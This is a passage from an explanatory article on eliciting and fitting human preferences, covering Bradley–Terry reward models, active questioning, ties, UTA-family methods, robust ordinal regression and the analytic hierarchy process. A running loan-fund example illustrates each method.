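Theory supports the same conclusion. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the value lost by acting on a network's scores. As comparisons are added, the bound shrinks faster when people clearly prefer the best option and more slowly when there are more inputs. For a fairly smooth reward (a smoothness of 2 in the paper's notation) and very clear preferences, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many comparisons with three inputs and 128 times as many with ten. Real networks may learn faster than the bound implies. A fund with a few hundred answers should still start with non-negative weights and add a curve where its staff describe a threshold.

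Developers can also constrain a complex model so that its score moves in only one direction as a feature increases. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) describes a YouTube ranking model, trained on pairs of videos, whose score could never fall when any one of its twelve features increased.

### What choices leave undetermined

If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters as answers accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites several proofs of this. Even then, the zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Luo and colleagues set the zero point by convention, making the scores of the available options sum to zero. The scores can therefore rank applicants but can't show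 whether anyone deserves a loan. If the fund wants to sort people into "fund now", "review" and "decline", someone has to set the boundaries separately.

The scale of the weights depends only on how consistent the answers are. Weights of 50, 30 and 20 give the same ranking as 5, 3 and 2, but they raise the probability of B over A from 0.556 to 0.905. Larger weights mean that the manager answers more predictably, not necessarily that she cares more about the applicants. If some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, doubling them always raises the likelihood, so the likelihood has no maximum. Analysts then add a penalty on large weights, which sets the scale. To compare two people's priorities, an analyst should first divide each person's weights by their total.

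Criteria that vary together cause a more serious problem. Suppose that in every question the applicant in greater hardship has also waited longer, by the same amount on the 0 to 1 scale. Only the sum of the weights on hardship and waiting time then affects the predictions, so weights of 5, 3 and 2 fit exactly as well as 5, 0 and 5. Both sets work until someone applies who is in great hardship but has only just joined the queue. More questions of the same kind won't help, so the analyst has to find or invent pairs in which the applicant in greater hardship has waited less time.

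### When comparisons beat ratings

The fund could instead ask caseworkers to rate applicants from 0 to 10 and fit a model to the ratings. Suppose Monday's caseworker gives A a 7 and B an 8, and Friday's stricter one gives C a 5 and D a 6. A model fitted to these ratings would attribute the higher scores of A and B to the applicants, when the difference may come only from the caseworkers. Fitting the model to the differences within each day avoids this mistake, because it then learns only that B leads A by one point and D leads C by one.

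In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyse this choice by splitting each average rating into a part that depends on the applicant and a part shared by everyone rated on the same occasion. Subtracting one rating from another on the same occasion cancels the shared part, however complicated it is. When the analyst picks the model from a finite list of candidates, this removes the error that the shared part causes. For linear models, neither approach is always better. Subtraction removes a bias but discards comparisons between occasions, so the weights become less precise if the applicants seen on one day are similar. If both caseworkers had applied the same standard, the fund would have lost useful information by ignoring the gap between Monday's ratings and Friday's.

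The analysis covers numerical ratings converted into differences. A plain choice of B over A carries less information because it doesn't record whether B was ahead by one point or five. The results support using comparisons when raters' standards vary, but they don't show that choices are better than ratings from one consistent caseworker.

### Choosing the next question

Since people tire of answering, analysts try to ask the most informative questions. Suppose the analyst knows only that the manager's weights are either 8, 1 and 1 or 1, 8 and 1. She would pick A over C with a probability of 99% under the first set and 1% under the second, so her answer would leave little doubt about which set is right. For B over D the probabilities are 20% and 85%, so that question is less informative. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) extends this reasoning to a distribution of possible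 weights. A simpler method is to ask about the pair whose scores are closest under the current model.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested both methods against random questions on simulated people, fitting a linear model to up to 50 answers from each person. When preferences were linear and stable, both methods learned faster than random questioning. When people who weighed ten features changed their minds after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random, and sometimes worse, because the outdated answers had shaped the later questions. The advantage also mostly disappeared when people followed if–then rules that a linear model can't represent. BALD still helped when noise affected only the final comparison of two scores, but it gave almost no benefit when a person's weights varied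 from one question to the next.

The same paper describes a kidney study in which real people showed some of this behaviour. Participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days, and many participants' weights shifted between days. On some repeated pairs, 10 to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, and answers varied more on pairs that people found difficult. The simpler selection method probably tends to select such pairs, because it picks close calls.

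Later results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared an active method with random pairs for training language models and found random pairs hard to beat. A modern language model already produces good candidate answers, so random pairs of them may be more informative than random pairs of loan applicants would be for the fund. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many methods use selection criteria from classical experimental design that don't suit preference data. Their own algorithms needed fewer answers than existing ones on real and synthetic data. Giordani and colleagues, in their work on Parkinson's disease, ask clinicians only about trade-offs that could change which drug is better for the patients concerned. The loan fund could likewise ask only about trade-offs between applicants near the cut-off.

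An analyst who isn't sure that preferences are stable and roughly linear should include a good share of randomly chosen questions. The analyst should leave some of these out of the fitting and use them to test the model, as in the heart transplant study, because a test on specially chosen pairs wouldn't show how well the model predicts ordinary ones.

### Ties and undecided answers

The manager may not want to choose at all. The Rao–Kupper model adds one parameter, θ, to allow for this. With Δ = s(a) − s(b), it sets

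P(a over b) = σ(Δ − log θ) and P(b over a) = σ(−Δ − log θ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ = 2, the manager picks B over D 37% of the time, picks D 30% of the time and is undecided 33% of the time. Between B and C, where the scores are further apart, she is undecided 26% of the time. The Davidson model instead makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two applicants' chances of winning.

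If an analyst discards undecided answers (ties), the remaining answers still follow Bradley–Terry under Davidson's model but not under Rao–Kupper. Under Davidson's model, discarding ties therefore loses information but doesn't bias the weights. There is limited evidence on which model better describes real people's answers. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) found that modelling ties improved reward models for language, but it had no human answers that included ties.

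Both models assume that people hesitate because two scores are close. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes an experiment in which 62 people could answer "flip a coin" to 15 questions about kidney patients, and another 60 had to choose. If undecided people had no preference, forcing them to choose would split their votes evenly. The researchers concluded that indecision isn't the same as random choice.

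Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, when little is at stake, from conflict, when large considerations nearly cancel out. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted differences between A and D add up to 0.17, ignoring their direction. Those between A and C add up to 0.54, but they mostly cancel, leaving a net difference of 0.08. With the thresholds from one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, the manager would be indifferent between A and D and conflicted between A and C. A Rao–Kupper model uses only the net difference, so it would predict fewer undecided answers for A and C.

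Flanigan and Si then simulated 40 sets of preferences to see what happens when undecided people have to choose. They tried three ways of choosing: tossing a coin, going by the most important feature that favours one candidate, and picking the candidate most like oneself. The fitted weights were wrong by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions lost little value on average, between 0.5 and 2.6% of what was at stake, but in the worst single case the loss was 17 to 39% of the largest amount at stake in any decision.

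Letting people say "undecided" avoided these errors and also made the estimated weights more accurate. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05, on a scale that runs to 2, after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced choices that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly and 0.34 when the analyst discarded undecided answers. Undecided answers help because they limit the difference between two scores in both directions, while a choice limits it in only one. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing. However, the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, while real people may say "undecided" to save effort.

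### From scores to decisions

Developers use reinforcement learning to train chatbots on a reward model because nobody can list and score every possible reply. The loan fund has only five applicants, so a computer can score them all. If the fund has one loan to give, it chooses the highest scorer. Flanigan and Si prove that this is also the best policy overall, provided the manager judges a policy by a weighted sum of the features of the people it selects. Reinforcement learning becomes useful when one decision changes the options available later. For example, giving a patient a heart today changes who is on the waiting list when the next donor heart arrives.

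With three equal loans to give, the fund picks the top three applicants: B, D and A. If the manager also wants at least one loan in each half of the city, and all three live in the north, a small optimisation program finds the highest-scoring set that meets the condition. It replaces A with E, and the fund can see that, under its own weights, the condition lowers the total score from 16.425 to 16.325.

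Loans of different sizes are harder because the scores' arbitrary zero point can change the result. Suppose £2,000 remains, B needs all of it, and A and D need £1,000 each. Adding up the scores favours A and D, by 10.825 to 5.6. Subtracting 5.3 from every applicant's score changes none of the model's predictions, but B then wins by 0.3 to 0.225. The analyst can't tell from choices between single applicants which result the manager would want, and so has to ask whether one large loan to B is better than two small ones to A and D.

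*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) notes that one group used learned preferences to design tie-breaking rules for kidney exchanges. The learned weights therefore matter only when the exchange's main objective leaves several allocations equally good.

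## Inferring a value function from examples with UTA

The manager of the loan fund may find it easier to rank a few applicants she knows well than to answer dozens of questions about pairs. UTA, which Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published in 1982, starts from such a ranking and searches for a value function that reproduces it. In the lecture *UTA Methods & Applications Part I*, Siskos (2018) suggests using past decisions, some of the current cases, or invented cases that are easy to judge as the examples to rank.

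### From a ranking to a linear programme

UTA divides the range of each criterion into equal intervals and lets value rise in a straight line within each one. Suppose the fund uses two intervals per criterion, which meet at 80% repayment, 5 points of hardship and 10 weeks of waiting. The unknowns are then six increments: r1 and r2 for repayment, h1 and h2 for hardship, and t1 and t2 for waiting. Each is the value an applicant gains by crossing one interval. An applicant partway through an interval gets a proportional share, so E, with 75% repayment, 6 points of hardship and 16 weeks of waiting, scores

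U(E) = 0.75 r1 + h1 + 0.2 h2 + t1 + 0.6 t2.

No increment may be negative, so a better value on a criterion never lowers a score (monotonicity). The increments must add up to 1, so that the worst possible applicant scores 0 and the best possible one scores 1 (normalisation). A criterion's weight is the sum of its increments. If each criterion has only one interval, the function is a weighted sum.

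Each example then becomes a constraint. If the manager ranks B above A, B's score must exceed A's by at least a small margin δ:

0.6 h1 + 0.4 h2 + 0.6 t1 − 0.75 r2 ≥ δ.

A tie between two applicants becomes an equation. A ranking of all five applicants needs only four constraints, one for each adjacent pair, because the other comparisons follow from those.

The constraints may conflict, so the analyst gives every example a two adjustable errors: σ⁺(a), the amount by which the function overestimates a, and σ⁻(a), the amount by which it underestimates a. The constraints apply to the corrected scores, U(a) − σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a), and the linear programme is to

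minimise Σ [σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a)]

subject to the example constraints, monotonicity, normalisation and non-negative errors. If the minimum is zero, at least one function reproduces every example. If it is above zero, no function of that shape does, and the analyst can add intervals or take the conflict back to the manager.

The additive form also assumes that the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on the values of the others. Some people's preferences violate this assumption, such as those of the kidney study participant who valued extra years of life only in patients without dependents.

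### What UTASTAR changed

The programme above is UTASTAR, a revision of UTA that Siskos and Yannacopoulos published in 1985. The original UTA had a single error term per example, which could raise a score but not lower it. Suppose a function gives three applicants 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, and gives 0.60 to a fourth whom the manager ranked last. The original method has to raise the other three, with a total error of about 0.27. UTASTAR can lower the fourth, with an error of about 0.10, which better reflects that only one score is out of place.

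UTASTAR also solved for the increments in value across the intervals, whereas UTA had solved for the values at the ends of the intervals. In experiments that Siskos summarises, UTASTAR needed fewer steps than UTA to solve the programme, left smaller total errors and produced rankings closer to the original ones.

Other researchers have changed the shape of the curves. For instance, *UTA-poly and UTA-splines* (2016) replaces the straight segments with polynomials and splines, which have no sharp corners.

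### Sorting cases with UTADIS

UTADIS adapts the method to ordered classes, such as "fund now", "review" and "decline". The manager assigns example applicants to classes, and the programme finds both the limits between classes and the increments. With the fund's original weights and limits of 0.50 and 0.54, B and D fall in "fund now", A and E in "review", and C in "decline". If the manager had put A in "fund now", A's score of 0.538 would fall short of the 0.54 limit by 0.002, plus any safety margin. UTADIS minimises the sum of these shortfalls.

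Assigning applicants to classes shows who deserves a loan at all, which choosing between them does not. This helps explain why analysts often use sorting methods to assess credit risk.

### Why many functions fit the same examples

A short ranking is usually consistent with many value functions. Siskos gives an example in which someone ranks five ways of crossing a city by price, journey time and comfort. Many functions fit the ranking with zero total error. In one, price has a weight of 0.94 and time 0.04, while in another, price has 0.05 and time 0.95. The solver's first answer gave comfort a weight of 0.40, all of it for being certain of a seat. None of the five options offered that, so the ranking contained no evidence about its value.

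The loan fund has the same problem. Suppose the manager has said only "B over A" and "D over E", and the analyst assumes a weighted sum. If we ignore the small margin δ, the weights that fit both answers form a triangle. The table lists the triangle's three corners and their average.

| Weights | Repayment | Hardship | Waiting | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most weight on repayment | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | D, A = B, C, E |
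| Most weight on hardship | 0.211 | 0.789 | 0 | C, B, D = E, A |
| Most weight on waiting | 0.516 | 0.242 | 0.242 | A = B, D = E, C |
| Average of the three | 0.433 | 0.487 | 0.081 | B, D, C, E, A |

Standard solvers for linear programmes tend to stop at a corner. Two of the three corners ignore waiting time, although nothing the manager said suggests that she does. UTASTAR therefore ends by finding, for each criterion, the function that gives it the greatest possible weight, and then averaging these functions. The last row of the table shows this average for the loan fund. The average fits the examples whenever the functions that went into it do, but the manager's answers support other functions equally well, so choosing the average is a convention.

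### Necessary and possible preferences

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, object that any such choice is either arbitrary or left to a decision-maker who may find the curves hard to interpret. Their alternative, robust ordinal regression, keeps every function that fits. One applicant is *necessarily* preferred to another if she scores at least as high under all of these functions, and *possibly* preferred if she does so under at least one. (The 2005 paper calls the relations "strong" and "weak"; later work, such as *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations* (2012), uses "necessary" and "possible".)

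x is necessarily preferred to y if the smallest value of U(x) − U(y) that the constraints allow is zero or more, and possibly preferred if the largest value is zero or more. A computer finds each value by solving a linear programme. The largest value for x against y is minus the smallest value for y against x, so each ordered pair needs only one linear programme, and five applicants require 20.

Before the manager answers anything, the only necessary preferences are cases of dominance, and the fund has none. Her answers can add necessary preferences and rule out possible ones. If x is necessarily preferred to y, and y to z, then x is necessarily preferred to z. The same inference isn't valid for possible preferences, because one value function may support the first preference and a different one the second.

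In the weighted-sum case, "B over A" and "D over E" together imply that B beats E. The differences between the rescaled rows, in the order repayment, hardship and waiting, are

B − A = (−0.375, 0.5, 0.3)

D − E = (0.375, −0.1, −0.7)

B − E = (0.125, 0.1, −0.3).

One sixth of the first difference plus one half of the second is (0.125, 0.033, −0.3). B − E equals this on repayment and waiting and is larger on hardship. Any non-negative weights that make the first two differences positive therefore also make B − E positive. The manager never compared B with E, but she can't prefer E without contradicting her earlier choices or abandoning the weighted sum.

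The two answers do not determine whether A or D ranks higher. Weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 fit both answers and put D ahead by 0.0075, but weights of 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22 also fit and put A ahead by 0.009. The order of six other pairs is also undetermined. B, C and D could each come first, but A and E could not, because B always scores at least as high as either.

One option in an open pair can still win under most of the admissible weights. If every point in the triangle counts equally, D beats A under 98% of them. B comes first overall under 43%, C under 29% and D under 27%. Stochastic ordinal regression, an extension of the method, calculates these shares. They help show how contested a result is, but counting the points equally is the analyst's assumption, and the manager has said nothing to support it.

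The open pairs are more useful for choosing the next question. If the manager adds "D over C", B must also beat C, because B − C equals half of D − C plus an advantage in waiting time. After these three answers, only applicants B and D can still rank first and receive the next loan.

Whether a preference is necessary also depends on which value functions the analyst allows. With two intervals per criterion, suppose r2 = 0.3, h1 = 0.5, t2 = 0.2 and the other increments are zero. Repayment then matters only above 80%, hardship only up to 5 points, and waiting only after ten weeks. The scores are 0.65 for D, 0.62 for E, 0.50 for B and C, and 0.425 for A. This function reproduces both of the manager's original answers but ranks E above B.

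Greco and colleagues' own method allows any additive function that never falls as a criterion improves, so it would not report that B must beat E or draw any other new conclusion from the two answers. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) describes relying on necessary preferences as conservative. With few answers, this approach may be too conservative to allocate a loan. A fund that uses the weighted sum to get firmer conclusions should first ask whether its staff recognise thresholds like these.

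### UTA's loss and the logistic loss

A reward model can use exactly the same additive function as UTA. What differs is the penalty for a poor fit. One variant of UTA that Siskos describes attaches an error to each pairwise comparison, which makes the two penalties easy to compare. If the manager prefers a to b and Δ = U(a) − U(b), they are

UTA: max(0, δ − Δ)

Logistic: log(1 + e^(−Δ)).

UTA's penalty is zero once the preferred applicant leads by δ, so every point in the triangle is equally good, apart from those in a thin strip at the edge. The logistic penalty keeps falling as the lead grows. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the penalty for "B over A" is still 0.587, and a larger lead for B would reduce it. The logistic penalty therefore favours wider gaps among functions that UTA scores equally, although the manager never said she wanted wide gaps.

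UTA and the logistic model also differ in how they handle repeated answers to the same comparison. Suppose ten caseworkers compare B with A, and nothing else limits the scores. If nine choose B, the logistic model sets B's lead at log 9, or about 2.2. If six choose B, it sets the lead at about 0.4. UTA sets the lead at δ in both cases, because a larger lead would only increase the penalty for the caseworkers who disagreed. UTA is therefore poorly suited to measuring how divided a group is, and it doesn't estimate the probability that the next caseworker will agree.

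Large mistakes have a similar effect under both methods. When Δ is far below zero, both penalties grow roughly in proportion to the size of the mistake, unlike a squared penalty.

### Loss functions on small reference sets

In their 2026 study of loss functions, Zhou and colleagues tested how much these choices matter when examples are few. Their first dataset is the QS ranking of 1,004 universities, with five criteria and four classes. QS calculates its totals from published weights, so a weighted sum can reproduce every class. They also simulated decision-makers with four criteria and four classes. In one simulation, an additive function determined every class. In another, 10% of the cases were labelled at least two classes away from the correct one.

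For each number of examples, they drew 100 reference sets, fitted every method to each set and tested it on the remaining cases. They chose settings such as the safety margin by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting to part of the reference set and testing on the rest. The statistical method was a proportional-odds model, which extends the logistic curve to ordered classes. In this model, the probability that a case falls in class k or below is σ(cₖ − U), where cₖ is the upper limit of class k.

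The table shows the percentage of test cases that each method put in the correct class.

| Method | QS, 20 examples | QS, 320 | Simulated, 20 | Simulated, 160 | Mislabelled, 20 | Mislabelled, 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTADIS | 81.2 | 97.7 | 72.4 | 95.2 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| UTADIS with a small penalty on uneven increments and class widths | 82.7 | 97.7 | 73.4 | 95.2 | 67.7 | 89.3 |
| Squared shortfalls, same penalty | 83.6 | 98.4 | 75.2 | 95.5 | 62.5 | 80.1 |
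| Squared for small shortfalls, linear for large ones | 83.2 | 98.4 | 74.5 | 95.4 | 67.4 | 89.5 |
| Centre of the functions that fit | 83.6 | 98.6 | 75.7 | 95.4 | – | – |
| Proportional odds | 84.5 | 98.2 | 75.8 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 86.8 |

Squaring accounts for only part of its apparent advantage on clean data. Of the 2.4-point gain over UTADIS with 20 QS examples, 1.5 points came from the small penalty and 0.9 from squaring. Using the Chebyshev centre (the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the set of compatible functions) worked just as well without squaring. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from avoiding the corners, as we would expect from the loan fund's triangle.

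Corner solutions are also unstable. In the simulation with 20 correctly labelled examples, removing one example changed the class of 13.5% of the test cases under plain UTADIS, compared with 3.2% with the small penalty. An applicant could reasonably complain if her class depended on whether the manager had judged one other person.

With mislabelled examples, squaring fell further behind UTADIS as the reference sets grew, and proportional odds came between the two. The Huber loss, which squares only the small shortfalls, avoided nearly all of the damage from squaring and kept most of its gain on clean data. It is a sensible default for an analyst who can't tell whether any of the examples are badly wrong.

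The results were different for human judgments. Zhou and colleagues used four published datasets in which people had sorted cases into between four and nine classes, with reference sets of 50 to 200 cases. No method exceeded 70% accuracy on any dataset. Squaring was significantly better than UTADIS in one of 12 comparisons and significantly worse in three, while proportional odds was better in 11. This favours the statistical approach for noisy judgments, although Zhou and colleagues don't explain why it did better. None of the reference sets came from a decision-maker working on her own problem, which is the situation UTA was designed for.

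### Penalising complexity and selecting criteria

With many criteria, the increments soon outnumber the examples. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, respond by looking for simple functions. They give each criterion a switch that is either on (1) or off (0), and minimise

C × (total error) + p × φ + (number of criteria switched on),

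where φ is the largest difference between neighbouring increments on any criterion, a measure of how sharply the curves bend. The analyst chooses C and p. A larger C gives a closer fit to the examples, and a larger p gives straighter curves, usually at the cost of more criteria. The switches turn the linear programme into a mixed-integer one, which is harder to solve but still within reach of standard software.

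They illustrate the method with an invented problem in which an expert makes eight comparisons among ten suppliers described by ten criteria. Two criteria with bent curves can reproduce all eight answers, as can three with nearly straight curves or four with perfectly straight ones. With five intervals per criterion, they found 17 sets of criteria that reproduce the answers but would no longer do so if any criterion were removed. Every criterion appears in at least one of these sets, but none appears in all of them.

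The paper treats the number of sets that contain a criterion as a sign of how likely the expert was to have used it. This inference is weak because the count depends heavily on which suppliers happened to be in the table. Green image, for example, appears in all three two-criterion sets, the simplest explanations available, yet its total of three is the joint lowest of the ten criteria. The 17 sets are better evidence that eight comparisons can't reveal which criteria the expert had in mind, so the analyst would learn more by asking the expert.

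Simplicity can also conflict with what an organisation has already decided. In the loan fund's weighted sum, repayment and hardship alone can reproduce "B over A" and "D over E", so a search for the fewest criteria would drop waiting time. But the fund's staff have agreed that waiting time should count. Before the analyst fits the model, they can set a minimum weight to keep it in, just as they can rule out negative weights.

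## Weighting criteria with the analytic hierarchy process

Reward models and UTA both infer weights from judgments about applicants. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, a person instead compares the criteria directly, judging, for example, how many times more important repayment is than hardship. The loan fund's manager needs to make only three such comparisons, one for each pair of criteria.

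### From ratio judgments to weights

The hierarchy has the goal at the top, the criteria below it, sometimes subcriteria below those, and the alternatives at the bottom. Saaty (1990), in *How to make a decision*, advises people to compare two elements at a time on a single property, and only elements of similar magnitude, because nobody can usefully compare the size of a football with that of Mount Everest. People answer on a scale where 1 means equal, 3 moderately more, 5 strongly more, 7 very strongly more and 9 extremely more. The even numbers are for answers in between.

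Suppose the manager rates repayment over hardship at 2, repayment over waiting at 3, and hardship over waiting at 2. The analyst puts these ratings in a matrix and fills in the reverse comparisons with their reciprocals.

| | Repayment | Hardship | Waiting | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.817 | 0.540 |
| Hardship | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.297 |
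| Waiting | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.550 | 0.163 |

If her answers were consistent, each entry would equal the ratio of two weights. They are slightly inconsistent, because two of them imply a ratio of 2 × 2 = 4 where she said 3, so the analyst needs weights that fit them approximately. One method takes the geometric mean of each row (here, the cube root of the product of its three entries) and divides each mean by the total of the means. The resulting weights minimise the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of her answers and those of the weight ratios.

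Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, uses the principal eigenvector instead. These are the weights w that satisfy

Mw = λw,

where M is the matrix and λ its largest eigenvalue. For repayment, 1 × 0.540 + 2 × 0.297 + 3 × 0.163 comes to about 3.01 times repayment's own weight, and the other two rows give the same multiple. With perfectly consistent answers the multiple would be exactly 3, the number of criteria, and AHP's consistency ratio is based on the excess. The two methods always agree for three criteria but can differ for four or more.

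With these weights, D scores highest on the rescaled data (0.570), followed by A (0.564), B (0.559), E (0.511) and C (0.451). Each weight is within 0.04 of its original value (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), but B falls from first to third.

A small change in one answer can also change who gets the loan. The table shows the scores if the manager changes only her answer about how much more important repayment is than waiting.

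| Repayment over waiting | A | B | D | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (equal to moderate) | 0.533 | 0.562 | 0.545 | B |
| 3 (moderate) | 0.564 | 0.559 | 0.570 | D |
| 4 (moderate to strong) | 0.586 | 0.557 | 0.586 | A and D tie |
| 5 (strong) | 0.602 | 0.555 | 0.598 | A |

### Judging criteria and choosing between applicants

Three ratio judgments are enough to determine the fund's weights, while a choice such as "B over A" only rules out some possible weights. But the manager may be less sure of a ratio than of a choice, because her ordinary work never requires her to state ratios.

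The two kinds of answer can conflict. The manager chose B over A in the earlier examples, but her AHP weights put A ahead by 0.005. AHP does not reveal this conflict because she never compares A and B as whole cases. An analyst can follow the ratio questions with a few choices between applicants and, if her answers conflict, ask her which answer she wants to change. In this case, lowering "repayment over waiting" from 3 to 2 would put B ahead of A.

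### The link with the Bradley–Terry model

AHP and the Bradley–Terry model both turn pairwise comparisons into numbers, and their calculations are closely related. Kabera and Haines (2013), in *A note on the statistical analysis of point judgment matrices*, treat an AHP answer a as odds, so the corresponding probability is p = a / (1 + a). An answer of 3 then means a 75% chance of preferring the first item. If item i has weight wᵢ, the Bradley–Terry model says that

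log(p / (1 − p)) = log wᵢ − log wⱼ.

Fitting this equation by least squares gives exactly the geometric-mean weights. Analysts usually fit Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood, which for the loan fund gives weights of 0.542, 0.296 and 0.162, almost the same as before.

Gyarmati, Orbán-Mihálykó and colleagues (2022), in *The incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process and Bradley-Terry model*, prove that the eigenvector, geometric mean and Bradley–Terry methods give the same weights when the comparisons are consistent, even if some are missing, provided the rest connect all the items. The weights differ when the comparisons are inconsistent. In one example with four items, they changed one probability in a consistent set by 0.2. The top item's weight was then 0.485 under the eigenvector method, 0.484 under the geometric mean and 0.466 under Bradley–Terry, and the ranking was the same under all three.

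Their simulations also showed that, for up to six items, the same sets of comparisons work best for AHP and Bradley–Terry. If people will answer only the minimum number of questions, the best plan is to compare one item with each of the others. With six criteria, that takes five questions instead of the 15 needed to compare every pair.

In *Priorities Derived from Pairwise Preferences via Saaty's Method and the Bradley-Terry Model*, Genest and M'lan (1996) interpret a ratio judgment as a record of wins and losses over a fixed number of contests. Kabera and Haines object that this number is arbitrary, since an answer of 4 could stand for four wins in five contests or 400 in 500. If every pair has the same number of contests, the choice affects how precise the weights appear but not the weights themselves.

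Despite the similar formulas, AHP measures how strong a preference is, while Bradley–Terry infers strength from how often people choose one item over the other. Suppose ten caseworkers all think hardship is slightly more important than waiting. In AHP, each would answer 2, and the group's combined answer would also be 2. In Bradley–Terry, the result would be ten wins to none, and there would be no best-fitting finite ratio because a larger ratio would always fit better.

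The results also don't imply that AHP and a reward model would give the fund the same weights. They apply when people compare the same items under both methods, in this case the criteria. The fund's reward model comes from comparisons of applicants, and its weights multiply the applicants' data.

### Rank reversal

So far the fund has used AHP only to weight the criteria, and has scored applicants over fixed ranges. In AHP's "distributive mode", the manager also compares applicants in pairs on each criterion, and the analyst scales the results to add up to 1 across all applicants. *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) drew attention to a consequence of this scaling called rank reversal, in which adding an alternative changes the order of the existing ones.

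Suppose the manager's comparisons match the ratios in the rescaled data, so that B counts as having 1.4 times D's hardship. A sixth person, F, then applies with 65% repayment, 5 points of hardship and 15 weeks of waiting. E dominates F because E is better on all three criteria.

| Applicant | Score before F applies | Score after F applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| B | 0.213 | 0.186 |
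| C | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| D | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| E | 0.204 | 0.172 |
| F | – | 0.113 |

B falls from first to third, although the manager hasn't changed any answer and F comes last. F's long wait raises the applicants' combined waiting score from 1.9 to 2.65, so the waiting weight of 0.163 is spread over a larger total and each week of waiting is worth 28% less. A point of hardship is worth 15% less, and a point of repayment only 4% less. B loses more than A and D do because B's advantages over them are in hardship and waiting.

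In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) attribute to Saaty and Luis Vargas one defence, that a new alternative can legitimately change the context of a decision. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but analysts need to identify the situations that suit it. The distributive mode doesn't suit a loan fund, because F's application has no bearing on whether B or A has the better case.

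The other defence is to switch to the "ideal mode", in which the analyst divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the total. *Addressing Criticisms of the AHP* (Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker, 2009) answers the critics by pointing out that this mode preserves rank. For the fund, it gives D 0.648, A 0.646 and B 0.641. Adding F doesn't change these scores because F isn't the best on any criterion.

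The protection is incomplete, however. Suppose applicant G joins the queue with the maximum hardship score of 10 but only a 60% chance of repayment. G comes last with 0.297, but raises the best hardship score from 9 to 10. Each point of hardship now counts for less, so A overtakes D by 0.640 to 0.631.

Fixed ranges and what Saaty calls absolute measurement both avoid these two reversals. In absolute measurement, people compare grades such as "excellent" and "very good" and then assign each alternative a grade. Both methods are also more practical for a system that scores a stream of applicants, because comparing 100 applicants in pairs would take 4,950 judgments for each criterion.

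### Importance without a stated range

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls AHP's rankings "arbitrary" and attributes the problem to hierarchic composition, the assumption that people can weight the criteria without considering the alternatives below them in the hierarchy. In the distributive mode, however, the value of each week an applicant has waited depends on the total time all applicants have waited.

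*Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (Wedley and Wijnmalen, 2004) shows that analysts can avoid reversals by linking the weights to the scaling. When F applies, the fund would multiply each weight by the ratio of that criterion's new total to its old total, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The weights would become 0.495, 0.305 and 0.200, and the original five applicants would keep their order.

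The manager's original answers remain ambiguous even with fixed ranges, because the AHP questions didn't specify which ranges she should consider. If she was thinking of repayment from 0 to 100% and the analyst assumed 60 to 100%, her intended order is B, E, C, D, A, which puts A last instead of second.

Swing weighting prevents this, and analysts can use it in AHP without changing the calculations. The analyst asks how many times as much a rise in repayment from 60 to 100% should count as a rise in hardship from 0 to 10.

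### Turning words into numbers

Saaty's scale treats "strongly more important" as five times as important, although the phrase has no such numerical meaning in ordinary English. He supports the scale with judgments he could check. In one test, people compared the brightness of four identical chairs placed 9, 15, 21 and 28 yards from a light. The geometric means of their answers give weights of 0.614, 0.225, 0.099 and 0.062. The inverse-square law gives 0.607, 0.219, 0.112 and 0.063.

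The agreement is impressive, but it concerns something people can see and physicists can measure. Holder (1990) criticises using physical laws to validate the method in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. Saaty's 1977 paper also cites the psychologist S. S. Stevens's finding that perceived ratios can be powers of the true ones, with exponents from about 0.3 for loudness to 4 for electric shocks, but nobody knows the exponent for the importance of hardship.

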